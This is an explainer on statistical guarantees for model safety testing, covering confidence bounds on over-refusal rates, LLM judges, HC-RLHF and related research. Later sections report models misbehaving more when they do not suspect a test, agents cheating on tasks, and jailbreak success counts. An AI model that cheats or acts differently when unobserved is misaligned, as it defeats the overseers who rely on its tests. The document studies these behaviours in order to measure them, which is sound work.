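With little data, the main drawback is that the algorithm returns nothing. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) studied predictions of whether young people leaving foster care would find full-time work. The constraints required the predictions to have better later effects than the existing classifier's for both Black and White youth. The researchers partly simulated these effects. When given fewer than 1,000 records, the algorithm never returned a classifier. It returned one 91% of the time with 4,096 records. None of its classifiers broke a constraint in 500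 trials, although the permitted violation rate was 10% for each constraint.

At 1,000 records, its classifiers were 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for other methods. The difference shrank as the data grew. Only part of the difference comes from requiring high confidence, because the other methods always broke at least one constraint, and meeting the constraints would probably have reduced accuracy somewhat even with perfect knowledge.

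The type of bound can be the largest factor in how much data is needed. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* reported that, in an early version of the job-applicant simulation, the algorithm needed about 500,000 data points with Hoeffding's inequality and 1,500 with Student's t, a wider gap than in the later version. With either bound, it predicted less accurately than ordinary regression, which ignored the constraint.

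A loose bound can also reduce performance without causing any rejections. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* uses an upper bound to limit how far any later prediction could differ between groups. On census data, the strict version returned a solution in every trial, but it kept the difference near zero when the limit was 0.2, and its predictions were relatively poor. The researchers then loosened the test by an estimated amount. Accuracy became comparable to that of other methods, and the algorithm usually returned a solution except with the smallest training sets, but the formal guarantee no longer held. The violation rate stayed within the intended 10%, but this is weak evidence because there were only ten trials at each data size, and even zero violations in ten trials would be compatible with a true rate of 26%.

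In language models, the protection has sometimes caused no visible loss in performance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* compared its method with Safe RLHF, which uses a similar constraint but has no margin or final test. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the high-confidence model's answer more helpful 55 times and less helpful 30 times. The high-confidence model also won more often on harmlessness. These results come from one trained model per method, so chance differences in training could explain some of the gap.

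The same paper tested five progressively tighter limits on a harm score, again with one run each. Safe RLHF met the three loosest limits and broke the two tightest, while the high-confidence method met all five. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, all 30 candidates passed the safety test and none was unsafe. Those candidates were evidently not close to the limit, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often the test would reject models that are.

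### Getting more information from the same tests

**Paired comparisons** reduce the data needed when the limit is relative to an existing model. Suppose the new model may refuse at most 2 percentage points more harmless requests than the old one, and each refuses 16 of 400. If the developer tests them on separate requests, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points and the upper bound is 2.3 points, so the new model fails. If the developer tests them on the same 400 requests and both refuse the same 12, plus four others each, they disagree on only eight requests. The standard error falls to 0.7 points and the upper bound to 1.2, so the new model passes. Reaching that standard error with separate requests would take nearly four times as much data.

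*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can estimate the number of items needed by simulation. Averaging several answers to each request helps more in these comparisons than in checking an absolute limit, because pairing has already removed much of the noise from the choice of requests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example where averaging 36 answers lets evaluators detect differences about a quarter as large as they could without averaging.

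**Stratified sampling** divides the requests into groups and tests more from the groups where the outcome is less certain. Suppose 20% of harmless requests mention something that sounds dangerous, and the model refuses 14% of them. It refuses only 0.25% of the rest, so the overall refusal rate is 3%. With 400 requests drawn at random, the standard error is 0.85 percentage points. If the developer instead draws 254 from the first group and 146 from the second, then weights the results by each group's share of real use, the standard error falls to 0.55 points. Random sampling would need about 970 requests to reach the same precision.

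But the developer must know those shares, and a wrong weight biases the result. The exact binomial bound also doesn't apply to a weighted average, and the normal bound is doubtful here because the second group will usually contain no refusals.

**Control variates** use a measurement that is easier to collect and correlated with the harder one. If the developer knows the easier measurement's true average and the sample average is above it, the harder measurement's sample average is probably too high as well, and the developer can correct for this. With a correlation of ρ, the best correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variance.

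### Combining human and automated labels

Having people label the answers is often the expensive part of a test. A second language model, called a *judge*, can label thousands more, but it makes mistakes. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives an example in which 100 human labels produce a noisy but unbiased estimate, and 5,000 automated labels produce a precise but possibly biased one.

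*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. Angelopoulos and colleagues, several of whom also developed Learn then Test, introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The estimate is

λ × (average judge label on the requests without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × judge label) on the requests with both

If λ is 1, the first part is the judge's refusal rate and the second corrects it by the judge's average error. If λ is 0, the judge has no influence. The method is a control variate whose average is estimated from a large sample rather than known. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. *PPI++* (2023) sets λ automatically and finds that the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone.

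Suppose people label 400 answers and a judge labels those and 10,000 more. The true refusal rate is 3%. The judge recognizes 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 1% of proper answers, so its labels alone would give an estimate of about 3.7%, however many answers it labelled. Combining the human and judge labels, using the best λ, reduces the standard error from 0.85 to 0.52 percentage points, the same as having about 1,070 human labels alone. For a measured rate of 3%, the normal upper bound drops from 4.4% to 3.9%. This bound is still an approximation, and the correction depends on only about a dozen refusals in the human-labelled sample.

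In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead use the human labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, then convert the limit into the rate the judge would report. This judge would report a true rate of 5% as 5.45%. The model passes if the judge's rate is far enough below that figure to allow for sampling error and errors in the two estimates.

Under their formula, this method beats human labels alone at low limits only if the judge raises very few false alarms. In the example, the judge helps if it wrongly flags 1% of proper answers, but at 2% the developer would do better with human labels alone. Proper answers outnumber refusals by 32 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate makes the judge's flags much less informative. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, prediction-powered inference usually detected safe models more often than their own method did, though their method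 has the advantage of showing what is wrong with a judge. Their simulations used a limit of 25%, where failures are much more common, and they warn that their normal approximation may lose accuracy when failures are rare.

People still have to provide some of the labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many are needed. It supports replacing people entirely with LLM judges only for well-defined, low-stakes questions, and treats expert ratings as the standard for safety assessments.

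### When a point estimate is good enough

A confidence bound limits false passes but not rejections of safe models. Whether this makes sense depends on the harm from a false pass, F, and the loss from rejecting a safe model, R. A developer who wants to minimize the expected loss should approve a model when

probability that it breaks the limit < R / (F + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. For a developer with no strong prior expectation about the true rate, this is roughly the same as comparing the point estimate with the limit. A 5% threshold implies that a false pass is 19 times as bad as a rejection, and a 1% threshold implies that it is 99 times as bad.

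Over-refusal may be closer to the first case. A model that refuses 5.5% of harmless requests annoys slightly more users than one that refuses 5%, and the developer can correct it in the next release. Rejecting a good model could let more harmful requests through in the meantime. A limit on how often the model gives real help with building weapons is different, because nobody can undo the harm.

The size of the likely violation matters too. With 4,000 requests, a model with a true rate of 5.5% would measure within the 5% limit about 9% of the time, and one with a true rate of 6% would do so less than 1% of the time. If an extra percentage point does little harm, the point estimate is adequate. It may also be adequate if whoever set the limit already included a margin. For example, if serious problems start only at 8%, a model with that true rate would measure 5% or less on 400 requests just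 over 1% of the time, so a further margin would duplicate protection the limit already provides.

These arguments apply only to a measurement on fresh data. They also require the developer to estimate F and R honestly, which is hard for someone who wants to release the model. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* argues that a shortage of data does not justify returning to methods with no guarantee, and suggests weaker guarantees instead. For example, the developer could raise δ to 20%, which allows 15 refusals in 400 instead of 12. A model exactly at the limit would then pass 15% of the time, compared with 56% under the point estimate.

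## What the guarantee does not cover

A confidence bound protects only against an unlucky sample. The developer still needs test requests from the right population, correct labels, and a metric that captures the harm. Even with all three, δ is easy to misread.

### How many approved models are bad

δ limits how often a bad model passes. The share of passing models that are bad also depends on how many bad ones the developer tests. Suppose a company tests 1,000 models over several years, each on fresh data. Of these, 900 break the limit and pass 5% of the time, which produces 45 false passes. The other 100 respect the limit and pass 80% of the time, which produces 80 correct approvals. So 45 of the 125 approved models are bad, or 36%.

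Colquhoun (2014) worked through the same numbers for drug trials in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*. Ioannidis (2005) made the argument well known in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Colquhoun (2015) pointed out in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)* that corrections for testing many candidates don't solve this problem, because they change nothing when each test has only one candidate.

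The 36% depends on the guess that one model in ten is good. If half were good, the share would be 6%. Loiselle and Ramchandra made this objection to Colquhoun in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, and calculated that the share falls to 5% when 55% of the hypotheses are true. Past results can replace the guess. For companies that run online experiments, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, put the typical success rate of new ideas at about 10% and the share of positive results that are false at 22%. This is lower than 36% because only half of a two-sided 5% error falls on the favourable side. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* cites an estimate of 14%, based on 5,322 p-values from medical abstracts.

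For the refusal test, 36% is probably too high, because models clearly over the limit pass much less often than 5% of the time. If the 900 bad models all have a true refusal rate of 5.5% and the 100 good ones have 2.5%, then 13% of the approved models are bad. Among those that only just pass, with exactly 12 refusals in 400, 39% are bad.

A safety margin during the search greatly reduces the share of approved models that are bad. If the good models had true rates of 4% instead of 2.5%, they would seldom pass, and 38% of the approved models would be bad. The company could also lower δ. In the original example, it would need a δ of about 0.5% to bring the share down to 5%, and enough extra data to keep the pass probability at 80%.

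Developers can sometimes limit the share of wrong decisions directly. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for a language model that grades answers, letting it give a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on human-labelled cases so that, with high confidence, at most a chosen share of the verdicts are wrong. To do the same for whole models, a developer would need many earlier models with known refusal rates, which few developers have.

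### When the population changes

In the earlier example, 20% of harmless requests mention something that sounds dangerous. The model refuses 14% of these and 0.25% of the rest, or 3% overall. If a news event raises that share to 40%, the overall refusal rate rises to 5.75%, although the model hasn't changed.

If the developer knows the new shares, *importance weighting* can adapt the old test results. Each result gets a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.4/0.2 = 2 for the dangerous-sounding requests and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the rest. If 11 of the 12 refusals came from the first group, the weighted refusal rate is

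(11 × 2 + 1 × 0.75) / 400 = 5.7%

The weights also make the estimate noisier, because a few results now count double. The standard error rises from 0.85 to 1.6 percentage points.

The developer often knows only a range for the new shares. *Worst-case reweighting* computes the bound for every mix in the range and keeps the highest, an approach similar to distributionally robust constraints. With the normal bound, this model passes only if the share of dangerous-sounding requests stays below about 23%, so the original test leaves almost no room for the mix to change.

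*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) builds both techniques into a Seldonian algorithm called Shifty. The user names a demographic attribute, such as sex, and gives either the new proportion of each group or a range for it. Shifty reweights the held-out data before the usual safety test. If the user gave ranges, a numerical optimizer looks for the mix with the highest upper bound. Shifty needs no data from after the change.

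In one experiment, classifiers used 1994 US census records to predict who earned over $50,000. The fairness constraints concerned race, and the proportions of men and women changed between training and deployment. A second experiment used the Brazilian student records, with constraints concerning sex and a change in racial proportions. The researchers drew the training and deployment data from a fixed population, so they could calculate exactly whether each classifier was fair after the shift. Classifiers from earlier methods sometimes broke the constraints, but Shifty's did not.

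The evidence is weaker that Shifty stays accurate and usually finds a solution. Giguere and colleagues reported that it lost no accuracy when it had enough data, and that it rarely returned No Solution Found. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments and confirmed the fairness result, but could not confirm that accuracy was unaffected. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), Shifty found no solution in up to five of ten runs at some settings. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) gave Shifty the exact new distribution, but Shifty's classifiers were still less fair than ones trained afresh on adjusted data. Shifty chooses among models trained on the original data, so it can reject a poor model but not improve it.

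Shifty's guarantee also requires that only the proportions change. In the refusal example, the guarantee holds only if the model still refuses 14% of dangerous-sounding requests after the news event. Reweighting cannot account for a kind of request that was missing from the test.

The best remedy for that is newer data. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes getting it by replaying recent user conversations with the new model answering in place of the old one. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, according to the researchers' own post, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. However, predicting the direction of a change is much easier than showing that a rate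 is below 5%, and users may behave differently once they have the new model.

### Harm that appears later

A bank's lending decisions may affect applicants' savings two years later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* extends the Seldonian approach to such effects. Its algorithm, ELF, applies importance sampling to records of past predictions and the outcomes that followed, then bounds the average later outcome for each group.

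The foster-care experiment described earlier also tested methods that enforce conventional fairness constraints, such as equal error rates. In every trial, all of these methods produced classifiers that violated the constraint on later outcomes for Black youth, including a quasi-Seldonian algorithm whose guarantee covered only the conventional constraints.

The ELF experiments simulated each later outcome as a mix of the classifier's prediction and random variation. As the prediction's influence decreased, ELF returned a solution less often, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. It did not return an unfair classifier at any setting.

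Population change is harder to avoid when effects are slow to appear. To learn what happens after two years, the bank needs records that are at least two years old, and the economy may have changed since then. ELF's guarantee holds only if conditions have stayed the same, which the researchers concede is less plausible the longer an effect takes to appear.

### Errors in the labels

Suppose an automated judge labels the model's answers and misses a fifth of the refusals, perhaps because they are polite and vague. A model that actually refuses 5.75% of harmless requests then appears to refuse 4.6%. It passes the exact test 7% of the time with 400 requests, 31% with 4,000, and 98% with 40,000. The bound applies to the refusal rate the judge reports, not the true rate, so enough data makes a false pass almost certain.

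If the developer knows that the judge misses exactly a fifth of refusals and never flags a proper answer, they can correct the bound by dividing it by 0.8. With 12 reported refusals in 400, the bound rises from 4.8% to 6.0%, and the model fails.

The miss rate is usually itself an estimate. If people identify 100 refusals and the judge catches 80 of them, its true detection rate could be as low as 71%. Splitting δ equally between this bound and the bound on reported refusals gives an upper bound of 5.2% / 0.71 = 7.3% on the true refusal rate.

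The general correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, also allows for false alarms:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate confidence interval that allows for sampling error in all three rates. In one of their examples, the judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Getting an interval 10 percentage points wide then takes about 200 human-labelled answers, even if the judge labels an unlimited number. An interval that wide is much too wide for a 5% limit. Having to estimate the judge's error rates also hurt performance in simulations by Feng and colleagues, where every practical method did worse than a test given the true rates.

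The correction can fail badly if the judge's error rates differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored each judge by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, so a judge that guesses scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected comparison could favour the worse one with high confidence.

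Tuning changes how a model writes, which can make a safety judge less accurate. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change in style alone could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' performance fell to near chance under the shifts that adversarial tests produce. If the search and the final test use the same judge, the search will also tend to favour models whose refusals the judge misses. The developer should therefore have people label a sample of answers from the final candidate, not from an earlier model.

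Published agreement rates can overstate how well a judge detects refusals. The judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) matched human labels on 95 of 100 responses, but 77 of those responses were refusals. When only 3% of answers are refusals, a judge that never reports one still matches human labels 97% of the time. Some responses are also hard for people to label. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier WildGuard matched 96.3% of the labels on which three annotators agreed, but only 89.5% of the majority labels across all responses. Many disputed answers complied only in part, so the measured refusal rate depends on how the developer defines a refusal.

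Some errors make a model look less safe than it is. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge missed 3 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones in a sample of 500, so a bound based on its labels would be too cautious. Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found for panels of similar judges.

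### What the metric leaves out

Even perfect labels measure only what the developer chose to count. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) reports how often safe answers contain typical refusal phrases, but warns that this is not an over-refusal rate, because its dataset lacks a set of ordinary harmless requests. An average also weights all refusals equally, so refusing to explain the symptoms of a heart attack counts the same as refusing to write a joke.

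An average can also hide a group that the model serves badly. If the refusal rate is 21% for a tenth of users and 1% for everyone else, the overall rate is 3%. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that a version of Claude withheld information more often from users with less education. The developer can set separate limits, but only for groups they have thought of, and each group needs enough data. A tenth of 400 requests is 40, too few for any model to pass a 5% limit.

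Ordinary test samples are too small to put a tight bound on the risk of rare catastrophes. By the rule of three, about three million disaster-free tests are needed to show with 95% confidence that a model causes disasters in fewer than one in a million uses. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if 520 prompts produce no harm, the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% should fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% should fall by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur checked eight published test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

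Kaur proposes using tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. In an invented example, a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 harmless results from ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But this approach requires knowing both percentages, and for rare disasters there may be no unsafe models to try the attack on.

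A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, and running more samples of the same test doesn't correct for this. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. More realistic tests should reduce the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the conversations that OpenAI replayed made models suspect a test about as often as real use did.

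### Does a guarantee create false assurance?

Because of these gaps, a statement such as "95% confidence that over-refusal is at most 5%" may do harm by sounding more complete than it is. The people who rely on it often see only the result. For example, *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark, gives each system a single overall grade to help nontechnical users decide matters such as whether to release it. Eiras and colleagues warn that good scores from unreliable judges could create a false sense of security. A confidence bound computed from those scores would make them look more rigorous.

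The main reply is that a point estimate has the same gaps and also ignores sampling error. Kaur adds that a laboratory can work out which specific claims a test supports before running it. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent real use, and good results must carry over to cases outside the test. A confidence bound deals only with sample size. Kaur compares this with medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led to larger and better-planned trials rather than the conclusion that trials are useless.

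Anyone who states a guarantee must also say when it would fail. Giguere and colleagues warn that Shifty's guarantee may not hold if the user gives the wrong range of proportions, if anything besides the proportions changes, or if the dataset is very small. A critic can check for each of these problems, which is harder to do when a paper reports only a score.

This reply is convincing only if the developer reports the conditions along with the number. For the refusal test, the developer would have to state when and where the 400 requests came from, who or what labelled the answers, and how often those labels were wrong. Otherwise the critics are right, because a reader will take the 5% as a promise about all future use.

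A developer who relies on a bound can also focus on reducing sampling error when the judge's errors matter more. With 400 requests, the measured rate must be 2 percentage points below the limit to allow for sampling error. A judge that misses a fifth of refusals raises the effective limit by 1.25 points, from 5% to 6.25%, so both errors matter. With 40,000 requests, the allowance for sampling error falls to 0.2 points, but the judge's error stays the same. More requests would still tighten the bound, but the developer would learn far more by checking the labels.

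## Use on language models and in automated research

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training steers the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Some versions include a limit on harm, and researchers have recently started to require that a confidence bound on the harm stay within that limit.

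### Safe RLHF: a limit on average harm

Someone comparing two answers may prefer one because it is more helpful or because it is less harmful, and a single score mixes these reasons. Dai and colleagues separated them in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Annotators judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. The first set of judgements trains a *reward model*, which scores how helpful an answer is, and the second trains a *cost model*, which scores how harmful it is. Training then solves

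maximize average reward subject to average cost ≤ d

where d is the limit, usually zero. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the method turns this into the single objective

reward − λ × (cost − d)

and adjusts the penalty weight λ as training goes on. Here helpfulness is the objective and harm is the guardrail metric. In the refusal example it is the other way round, since the developer wants to catch harmful requests and limits the loss of helpfulness.

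Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the trained model's true average cost is within the limit. The average can also be low even when a few answers are terrible. If 99 answers each have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 100, the average is about −4, well below zero.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports that safety training lowered the average harm score of a small Qwen model from 0.43 to 0.35, but the score for its most harmful answers rose from 0.71 to 0.74. To address this, the paper proposes fine-tuning under a chance constraint on harm.

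### Adding a margin and a final test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, kept the separate reward and cost models but turned the method into a Seldonian algorithm, HC-RLHF. After training, the algorithm scores the model's answers to held-out prompts with the cost model and returns the trained model only if

average cost + t × s/√n ≤ τ

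Here, s is the standard deviation of the costs, n is the number of held-out prompts, τ (tau) is the limit, and t comes from Student's t distribution. When δ is 10% and there are 4,000 prompts, t is 1.28 and the allowance is only 0.02 standard deviations.

The constraint during training is much more pessimistic:

average cost + K × s ≤ τ, with K = 4 × t/√B + 2 × t/√n

B is the number of answers in each training step. The multipliers 4 and 2 are rules of thumb that worked well in the researchers' trials. They trained on four processors with 32 answers on each, so B was 128 and K was about 0.5. The search target is therefore half a standard deviation inside the limit, a margin about 25 times the allowance in the test.

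The experiments used three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers fine-tuned each on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They then trained the reward and cost models on a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. The main baseline was Safe RLHF with the same reward and cost models.

An automated judge (GPT-4o mini, according to the appendix) compared the two methods' answers. The table gives the number of prompts on which it chose each method's answer. The overall comparisons used 83 prompts about topics such as crime and privacy, and the others used 100 random test prompts.

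| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Overall | 23 | 46 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall | 29 | 37 | 17 |

The helpfulness results are too lopsided for the choice of prompts to explain. The overall result for Llama is weaker evidence, because two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 23 to 14 nearly one time in five.

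The gain in helpfulness is surprising, because a tighter limit on harm can only reduce the best helpfulness a model could reach. Something else in the training probably explains it, possibly the optimizer, since HC-RLHF used a variant of REINFORCE and the original Safe RLHF used PPO. The gain in harmlessness could come entirely from the wide margin. A useful further baseline would be Safe RLHF aimed half a standard deviation inside the limit, with no final test.

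The evidence on the error rate is also limited. The 30 trials described earlier, none of which produced an unsafe model, give an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, only just below the permitted 10%. The researchers drew the 30 training sets by resampling one dataset, so the trials were not fully independent.

### What HC-RLHF guarantees

The guarantee covers the average score from the learned cost model. No person labels the new answers in the safety test, so if the cost model underrates some kind of harm, the test will too, however many prompts it includes. Training makes this worse by favouring answers whose harm the cost model underrates. Chittepu and colleagues describe the same problem for reward models, where predicted reward can keep rising while the answers' real quality falls.

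There is a further difficulty with the limit itself. The cost model learns from comparisons, using the formula

probability that people judge A more harmful than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(cost of A − cost of B))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two costs. If A's cost is 2 higher than B's, it gives 88%, whether the costs are 1 and −1 or 101 and 99. The comparisons therefore cannot determine which cost separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, so that zero marks the boundary between them. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so a limit of zero has no clear interpretation until someone checks it against human labels.

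The constraint also applies only to the average cost, so the guarantee permits a few very harmful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes RAD, a 2026 successor from Chittepu and colleagues, as constraining the whole distribution of costs instead. Such constraints usually require the new model to exceed each level of harm no more often than a reference model does.

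### Certifying a prompt or a threshold

A developer can often change a model's behaviour by rewriting its instructions or adjusting a filter, without retraining it. This leaves fewer options to compare, so the corrections for testing many candidates work well.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applies confidence bounds to the choice of prompt. Developers usually write several prompts and keep the one with the best average score on validation data, but that prompt can still produce very poor answers for some users. The method computes an upper bound on each prompt's risk and chooses among the prompts whose bound is acceptable. The risk can measure the average outcome, the worst outcomes or how unevenly the harm falls. The paper tests the method on open-ended chat, summaries of medical questions and code generation, and extends the bounds to some changes in the population.

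For robots, *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the same exact binomial test as the refusal example to certify thresholds that keep the rate of failed tasks below a limit. As in Learn then Test, the guarantee covers all the certified thresholds at once. The proof assumes the stored examples the robot consults stay fixed, so a robot that keeps adding to its memory would need a new test.

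*MultiRisk* (2025) sets several thresholds in sequence, each with its own limit. Its experiments filtered a language model's answers for both harmfulness and uncertainty.

Some thresholds are guaranteed to work only on the sample used to set them. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes setting the threshold of a harmful-request classifier at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier misses none of them. The reasoning behind the scenario approach can extend this guarantee to new requests. If the examples are a random sample of 400 harmful requests that the classifier never trained on, the true miss rate is at most 0.75% with 95% confidence. If the classifier did train on them, catching them all is only weak evidence that it will catch new ones. A single harmful example with an unusually low score can also lower the threshold so far that the classifier blocks many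 harmless requests.

### Certifying single answers

Other methods decide whether to trust each answer individually. For example, a hospital that uses a model to draft radiology reports could use *Conformal Alignment* (2024) to choose which drafts to trust. The method trains a predictor of whether a draft meets the hospital's standard. It then compares each new draft's predicted score with the scores of earlier drafts that failed the standard, and selects the new draft only if few of those scored as high. Doctors review the drafts it doesn't select.

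The guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of bad drafts among those selected. This suits a hospital that processes thousands of drafts and can tolerate some errors. A developer could not use it to determine whether a particular model over-refuses.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses the two main gaps in HC-RLHF. It calibrates a machine's scores against human ratings of harm, which it treats as the truth, and it controls the tail of the harm distribution as well as the average. The method does not retrain the model, and its guarantee holds for finite samples, but the developer has to pay for the human ratings.

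*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) comes closest to the refusal example. As the model writes an answer, a filter estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe. If this probability falls below a threshold c, the filter blocks the next word. Blocking is unnecessary when the answer would have been safe anyway, much like refusing a harmless request.

If the estimates were exact, the share of safe answers that trigger the filter would be at most c/p, where c is the threshold and p is the probability of a safe answer at the start. For example, if 80% of answers to a prompt would be safe and the threshold is 4%, at most 5% of the safe answers would trigger the filter. The argument is the same as for the betting bound. Among answers that end safely, p divided by the current probability of a safe answer behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game,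 which rarely grows large.

The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee may fail because real estimates are not exact. They therefore also choose c using a formal test on fresh data, which keeps the rate of unnecessary blocking below a chosen level.

### How agents that tune models are scored

AI agents now tune language models with little human help, and *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well they do it. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results on this benchmark as a percentage for each agent on each of seven tasks, along with a weighted average. When agents started from Qwen3-4B-Base, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 averaged 30.8%, and Claude Code with Kimi K3 averaged 30.3%.

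An average of this kind doesn't require a minimum score on each test. Kimi K3's model scored 0% on BFCL, a test of using software tools, while the Codex agent's model scored 93.5%, but good results on other tests made up for the 0%. Some of the differences could also be due to chance. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, the three agents' models scored between 15.0% and 18.9%, and the standard error for 30 questions is about 7 points.

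*RSI Arena* (2026) scores agents' models on 20 benchmarks, including safety tests. A language model judges nine of the 20. The organizers had to use a different judge for two safety benchmarks because the first refused to grade some harmful answers. Dropping the ungraded answers would have biased the score, since they were probably among the worst. To check their set-up, the organizers compared their results with published scores for one model on six benchmarks. The largest difference was 2.7 points, on a benchmark with 100 questions, and sampling error alone could easily produce it.

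*ReSI* (2026), a method for repeatedly improving a model's safety, measures both sides of the trade-off in the refusal example. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a fully harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o. Benign compliance is the share of harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark that the model answers in full, so partial refusals count as over-refusal. Both are plain fractions that don't account for sampling error. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, and a model could refuse at most 6 of them (2.4%) to show that over-refusal on similar prompts is at most 5%. That result would not establish a 5% rate among ordinary users, because XSTest's harmless prompts are designed to look dangerous.

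*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a better structure. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce one fault at a time, such as deception or flattery. The researchers then tested the best method for each fault on a benchmark not used in the search and in open-ended conversations run by an auditing tool. The improvements carried over to both, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Testing only the best method on new data keeps the winner's curse from inflating the reported gain.

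### What public safety results report

The security company Gray Swan publishes the results of its own safety tests on new models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker's front page gives each model's average rate over 25 scenarios, such as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. It doesn't show the number of runs or an interval beside these figures.

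The news report *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the missing detail. It describes 11 environments and five repeats of each scenario variant, but doesn't give the total number of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If a company limited cheating to 5% of runs, this model would meet the limit on its point estimate but not on the upper end of its confidence interval.

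That interval is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. If the total number of runs is actually much larger, the results are probably clustered within scenarios, and Gray Swan would need more scenarios, not more repeats, to narrow the interval.

Even so, sampling error cannot plausibly explain the large differences, such as the gap between the leading models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs.

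Gray Swan publishes counts for its public competitions, where people try to break models' safeguards. In one set of figures, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. Sampling error would be negligible if the attempts were independent, but all the successes came from 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, so the rate depends on the skills of a fairly small group.

### A protocol for the refusal example

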